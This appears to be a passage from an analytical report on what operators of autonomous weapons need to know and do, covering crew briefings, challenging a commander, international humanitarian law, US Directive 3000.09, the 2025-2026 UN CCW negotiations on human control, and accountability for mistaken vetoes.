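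A useful briefing explains how a fault affects the information the crew relies on. For example, "A missing reply means almost nothing tonight, so call the aircraft before you fire" is more useful to an operator than "IFF intermittent," which only describes the equipment. Drzymala and colleagues found that poor briefings on threats cause a similar problem, because operators then do not know which enemy actions could distort what the system shows them. The briefing should be short, because an operator who hears about 30 faults will probably remember the wrong ones.

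At a handover, the incoming operator should repeat back the weapon's mode, current faults, expected friendly flights and any doubtful tracks while the outgoing operator is still there to correct mistakes. The *Gettysburg*'s change of watch and the near-collision of two airliners, both described earlier, are good evidence that a poor handover can be dangerous, but they do not measure how many errors a read-back would catch.

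### Challenging the person who decides

An operator who spots an error must still persuade whoever holds the veto. Airlines train crews for this through crew resource management, which teaches them to use all available information, equipment and colleagues. Crews learn to divide work, watch for one another's mistakes and speak up.

The evidence for coordination training is stronger than for most watch routines, though it comes from aviation. Hawley and Mares cite Army-sponsored research by Grubb and colleagues (1995), in which this training significantly improved aircrews' performance, by as much as keeping the same people together as a crew. This is encouraging for armies that move operators often. However, better overall performance does not prove that a junior crew member will stop a senior officer's mistaken shot. A force should test that directly with an exercise in which the decision-maker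 deliberately pursues a wrong identification.

Casner and colleagues deliberately removed this safeguard by having the co-pilot in their simulator carry out orders without pointing out anything unusual. The poor results are therefore those of pilots without a colleague who speaks up, and a real cockpit crew might have caught some of the errors. A weapon crew whose members only relay data when asked is in much the same position.

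A crew member who raises a challenge should state the fact and the action it calls for, as in "Track is climbing on an airline route, recommend veto". A busy officer can more easily dismiss a question like "Are we sure about that one?" If the officer doesn't answer, the crew member should repeat the challenge, and exercises should reward this even when the challenge turns out to be wrong.

The commander must also decide beforehand what effect a challenge has. If two minutes remain, a specific objection can pause the engagement while someone makes a radio call. With less than 10 seconds, as in the Tornado case, the crew has no time to argue and must rely on the threshold for doubt its commanders set in advance.

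## What law and military policy require of the operator

No treaty sets out what the operator of an autonomous weapon must know. Operators must follow their own force's policies and international humanitarian law (IHL), the general law on how armed forces fight.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, is the closest thing in international humanitarian law to a duty to intervene. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. It also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. "Attack" includes defensive fire, so the rule covers air defence.

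These duties protect civilians, so they applied to the *Vincennes* when it fired on an airliner. They do not protect a force's own pilots, and a crew that shoots down a friendly jet by mistake has usually not broken IHL. Friendly aircraft depend on military policy for protection.

### Three proposed standards and one crew

Campaigners and scholars have proposed more specific standards, which differ in how they apply to the frigate in the earlier example. Its air-defence system is in automatic mode and rates a climbing airliner as hostile, and the operator has 150 seconds to veto the shot.

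The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want limits on these weapons, set the most demanding standard in 2014. It requires a commander or operator to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and be able to react to any change since the attack was planned. ICRAC also asks for time to deliberate and a quick way to stop the attack. The frigate's crew would have to know that the airliner left late, and as much about every other aircraft nearby. No real crew has such a complete picture, so the standard, taken literally, would rule out automatic mode altogether, even against a salvo of missiles that leaves no time to approve each shot.

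Article 36, a British campaign group named after the Protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons, asks for "adequate contextual information". Operators and planners need to know about the target area, why the system has proposed this target, the mission's purpose and the effects the attack will have. On the frigate, the display would have to list the reasons for the "hostile" label, and someone would have to give the crew the flight schedule. How much information is adequate remains open, but a workable standard is enough for the crew to tell whether its doubt about a track exceeds the threshold its commanders have set.

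The advocacy group Article 36 also wants a person to start each attack with a positive action. The frigate meets this requirement if switching to automatic mode counts as that action, but not if every shot is a separate attack.

By the legal scholar Tim McFarland's test, people must be able to intervene enough to meet the duties they already have. With 150 seconds and a report of a late airliner, the frigate's operator must be able to veto the shot, because Article 57 requires the attack to be cancelled once the mistake is apparent. An operator who has only ten seconds can do very little, and most of the duty falls on whoever decided to use automatic mode near an airline route.

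| Standard | What the crew must know | Automatic mode with 150 seconds to veto | Automatic mode with 10 seconds to veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC | Everything relevant in the target area | Only with a full picture | Ruled out |
| Article 36 | Enough about the area, the label, the mission and the effects | Acceptable if switching on the mode counts as starting the attack | The same, but most of the information must arrive beforehand |
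| McFarland | Whatever the crew's legal duties require | Acceptable if the crew can check and veto | Acceptable if commanders have met the duties beforehand |

McFarland's test fits fast defensive weapons best, but it demands less of an isolated crew with poor equipment, because the law requires only feasible precautions and such a crew can do less. It would have required little of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Commanders' own duties have to address this weakness, including the duty to take feasible precautions when they choose a weapon and decide how to use it.

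Some weapons make all three standards easier to meet. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, points out that older defensive systems sit beside their users, who can notice changes and switch the system off. Their target profiles are also simple, so an operator is more likely to understand what might trigger them. A gun that fires at incoming missiles close to the ship has these advantages, but they help much less when the target is 50 kilometres away and the crew sees only a symbol.

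### US Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, introduced at the start, is more detailed than IHL about the operator. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not define "appropriate", and American officials have described the term as deliberately flexible. The directive does not require a human to approve each shot, or even to supervise the weapon. A commander may exercise that judgment when deciding to use the weapon.

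The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must train operators and commanders in what the weapon can and cannot do under realistic conditions. People who use the weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement.

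Unlike Article 57, the directive also covers friendly fire, because it aims to reduce "unintended engagements" of every kind. It requires feedback on system status, which might have helped the new watch on the *Gettysburg*. It does not require information about the airspace, so a display could report the weapon's status perfectly and still omit the late airliner. The directive also sets no minimum score or success rate for operators.

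Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or saturation attacks, provided they do not target people. The frigate's system would probably qualify. The exemption removes one outside check on the kind of weapon whose operators have most often had to intervene, though it is understandable because forces have used such weapons for decades.

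In 2026, Sari still works from the 25 January 2023 version of the directive. It defines an operator as a "person who operates a platform or weapon system", which covers anyone at the console, whatever they know. Because the directive is policy and not statute, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, but the defence authorisation act for 2024 requires it to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a change.

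### The UN draft of December 2025

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons and whose members decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked from a draft that the chair kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, published as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), records provisional agreement only. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

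Its central requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is needed for the use and effects of these weapons to comply with international law. Those responsible for a weapon must be able to adequately anticipate and control its effects. The system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human involvement, including by learning during the mission. Several other measures concern the operator more directly.

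| Measure | What it would give the frigate's crew | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timely deactivation "and/or" self-deactivation or self-destruction | A way to stop the weapon | A state could provide only the automatic kind |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Fewer possible errors before anyone reacts | How tight the limits should be |
| Understandable interfaces | A display the crew can read | Whether it must show facts from outside the weapon |
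| Training in the weapon's capabilities and limitations | A better idea of when to doubt a label | How to handle circumstances that nobody anticipated |
| Measures against automation bias | Some protection against accepting wrong labels | Which measures, and how to test them |

Almost all of these are things that states "should" do, but the prohibitions are firmer. For example, a state may not use a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires in the circumstances.

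The gap in the training provision is the most serious for intervention. Personnel are to learn the weapon's limitations "in the anticipated circumstances" of its use, but operators matter most in circumstances that designers failed to anticipate. The draft calls for realistic simulations, and a state could include surprises in them, but it could also comply by rehearsing only familiar attacks.

The draft never mentions situational awareness. It calls for people to understand the weapon, which is part of what they need, but not for the crew to know what is happening around the weapon while it operates. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the interface and training measures in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) because they help users reach a "functional understanding" of the system. The frigate's crew could have an excellent functional understanding and still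 not know about the late airliner.

The draft can reasonably be read as implicitly requiring operators to know the situation, since nobody can anticipate and control a weapon's effects without that knowledge. But an implicit requirement leaves a navy without a list of facts to supply and testers with nothing to measure. A clause on the information operators need during use would be more helpful.

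### What changed by September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed to it.

The December draft defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology. The report instead describes a combination "operating together" that can find and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new wording could cover loose networks, in which different sensors and computers identify, validate and engage a target as circumstances change. This would make the lawyer's work harder and also the operator's, since an operator who does not know which radar supplied a track cannot tell whether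 a fault in that radar matters.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped its references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and blames Russia, the United States and other states for weakening it. Removing design is unfortunate for operators, because engineers decide early whether a missile can receive an abort command or a display can show its evidence. The loss may be partial, since the group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told delegates later in September that the report still contains measures against risk at various stages of a weapon's life (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript of a preparatory meeting). Those measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated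 effects.

Human Rights Watch also counts predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the losses. These words were in an older draft but were already missing from the December 2025 draft, so they were not conceded in the final week. The organisation's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) had asked for their return in January.

Human Rights Watch writes that the report's legal scope narrowed from all international law to international humanitarian law (IHL) alone, while the chair spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is potentially wider. The difference matters little to a crew deciding whether to veto a shot, because both accounts include IHL, which contains the duties to verify a target and cancel an attack.

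The chair also changed the December draft's "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Delegates spent much of the final week arguing about the order of these terms.

### The dispute over a capacity to intervene

Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the system operates. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript, records the debate that followed.

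Singapore objected that the Irish wording seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. Such control would also be unworkable in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person probably could not intervene meaningfully.

Israel had a similar worry that the phrase "human judgement and control", read as a single concept, could suggest that someone must control the weapon throughout its operation. It argued that people can also exercise judgement when they design the weapon, choose its settings, plan the mission or decide whether to activate the weapon, so it welcomed the new word order.

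The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for international humanitarian law, took a position between the two. It agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but said it does require control over the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack. For instance, setting a minimum target speed above that of any airliner would control the weapon's effect on airliners without giving the operator a veto.

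Singapore's objection is sound if the Irish wording applies to every shot. Suppose the frigate's system stays in automatic mode for six hours and each engagement lasts 12 seconds. Nobody can reliably reconsider a shot in 12 seconds. But the captain can switch the mode off at almost any time in the six hours, for example when an airliner takes off, and a duty to preserve the captain's ability to do so is practical.

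Norway argued roughly that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. It also cited the duty of constant care in Article 57, which requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Finland still wanted to drop the words about the whole operation, because every weapon passes a point after which nobody can call off the attack. It added that an autonomous weapon might abort by itself even then. That is an advantage, but only for problems the weapon can detect, which do not include the late airliner.

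Pakistan made the strongest reply to Israel. If it is enough for a commander to decide in good faith, before activation, that an attack will be lawful, then that decision replaces control, and the state has met its obligation whether or not anyone could restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, which is how a person behaves, from capacity, which is what a person can do. The earlier case of drones sent after a tank formation supports the distinction, since care at launch could not redirect the drones once the tanks had scattered.

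The two sides agree on more than their statements suggested. Norway, Pakistan and Ireland all accepted that people need not control the weapon directly and constantly, and Israel accepted that humans must exercise judgement somewhere. The open question is what people must still be able to do after activating the weapon. They may not need any way to intervene when a gun defends a ship for a few seconds. But if a drone searches a valley for an hour, an operator or commander should be able to stop it, or the mission should be narrow enough that nobody needs to.

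Delegates also disagreed about whether the practical measures are compulsory. The ICRC called them a minimum and pointed out that some require only that users be able to do something, such as deactivate the weapon. Israel and Canada treated the measures as tools to choose from according to the context, and China wanted deactivation features only "as needed".

The chair's proposal that week dropped the limit on the number of engagements. Denmark approved, but the ICRC, Norway and Nigeria wanted the limit back. Norway argued that a weapon's results stay closer to what its commander intended if it needs fresh authorisation after a set number of engagements. The limit also works when the operator is too late to intervene, so it deserved a clearer place in the text than a general reference to the scale of an operation.

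### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. In October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed that states negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A protocol would bind the states that joined it.

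On 21 November the conference agreed to something weaker than a treaty mandate. Jurist reports that the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, and left open whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Because the conference decides by consensus, their opposition could block a treaty mandate, even though the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

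Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The September text gives the negotiators agreed language to start from. But according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated before the text was adopted that its elements create no new legal obligations. Until at least 2028, a weapon crew's duties will therefore come from existing IHL and from national rules such as the American directive.

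### Who answers for a failed or mistaken intervention

States broadly agree that a machine cannot be responsible for an attack. Under the December 2025 draft, states and individuals remain accountable throughout a weapon's life, and states must investigate incidents that may have violated international humanitarian law. The draft does not specify which individual should be held accountable when an operator fails to stop a wrongful shot.

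If the frigate's operator lets the system shoot down the airliner, a war-crimes conviction is unlikely, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if the person therefore lacked the required state of mind. An operator who honestly believed the airliner was a missile did not intend to attack civilians.

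Military discipline covers more conduct, since a force can punish negligence. If a colleague clearly reported the late airliner and the operator ignored the report, the operator has a case to answer. If nobody passed on the flight schedule, those who organised the watch are at fault. Investigators should look at the designers and the officials who accepted the system if the display concealed a failed receiver, and at the commander who drew up the rota if the operator had been awake for 20 hours.

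The doctrine of command responsibility covers commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, so it does not apply if the operator committed no crime. This makes it harder to hold commanders criminally responsible, but they can still answer for their own decisions, such as using automatic mode beside an airline route with a crew that had no radio contact with air traffic control.

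Panama argued in September that human control is necessary partly so that courts can establish who is responsible. This is true, but a state could put a person at the console who has a veto and no realistic chance of using it well. That person would be easy to blame for harm they could not realistically have prevented. Nigeria and Bangladesh both warned against human involvement that is only nominal or procedural. Operators should be held responsible only to the extent that they can actually intervene.

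The state may have to pay even when no individual is at fault. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do. States often pay without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed by the *Vincennes*.

An operator can also be wrong to override the machine. If the operator orders an attack on an aircraft that the system correctly labelled an airliner, a human has chosen the target and the ordinary rules on attack apply. The label makes the mistake harder to excuse, because the operator had a specific warning and needed a good reason to reject it.

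If the operator instead vetoes a shot at a real missile, the ship's crew may die, but the operator has not broken IHL. The operator is subject only to military discipline, where there is a serious danger of being judged in hindsight, as in the Patriot reprimand. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a track is a missile that would kill 30 sailors, and a 20% chance that it is an airliner carrying 290 people. On the assumptions used earlier, firing would lead to 58 deaths on average and a veto to 24, so the operator should veto. But the track will turn out to be a missile four times out of five, so an inquiry that judged by results would usually condemn the better decision.

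If a force punishes such vetoes but excuses operators who followed the machine, its crews have a reason to follow it. No amount of training against automation bias is likely to overcome that incentive. But if the force excused every veto, crews could protect themselves by stopping every doubtful shot.

The better rule is to judge operators by what they could reasonably have known at the time. A tribunal at Nuremberg applied this principle in 1948 when it acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needless destruction in Norway, because the situation as he saw it could have justified his orders. In the September talks, Israel was open to a similar American suggestion that people weigh the relevant factors in good faith on the information reasonably available. On its own, this rule would reward a state for keeping its operators ignorant, so it must be paired with a second inquiry into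 why the information was unavailable and a recording of what the crew's displays showed. Commanders should be held responsible for any threshold for doubt they set, and operators for how they applied it.
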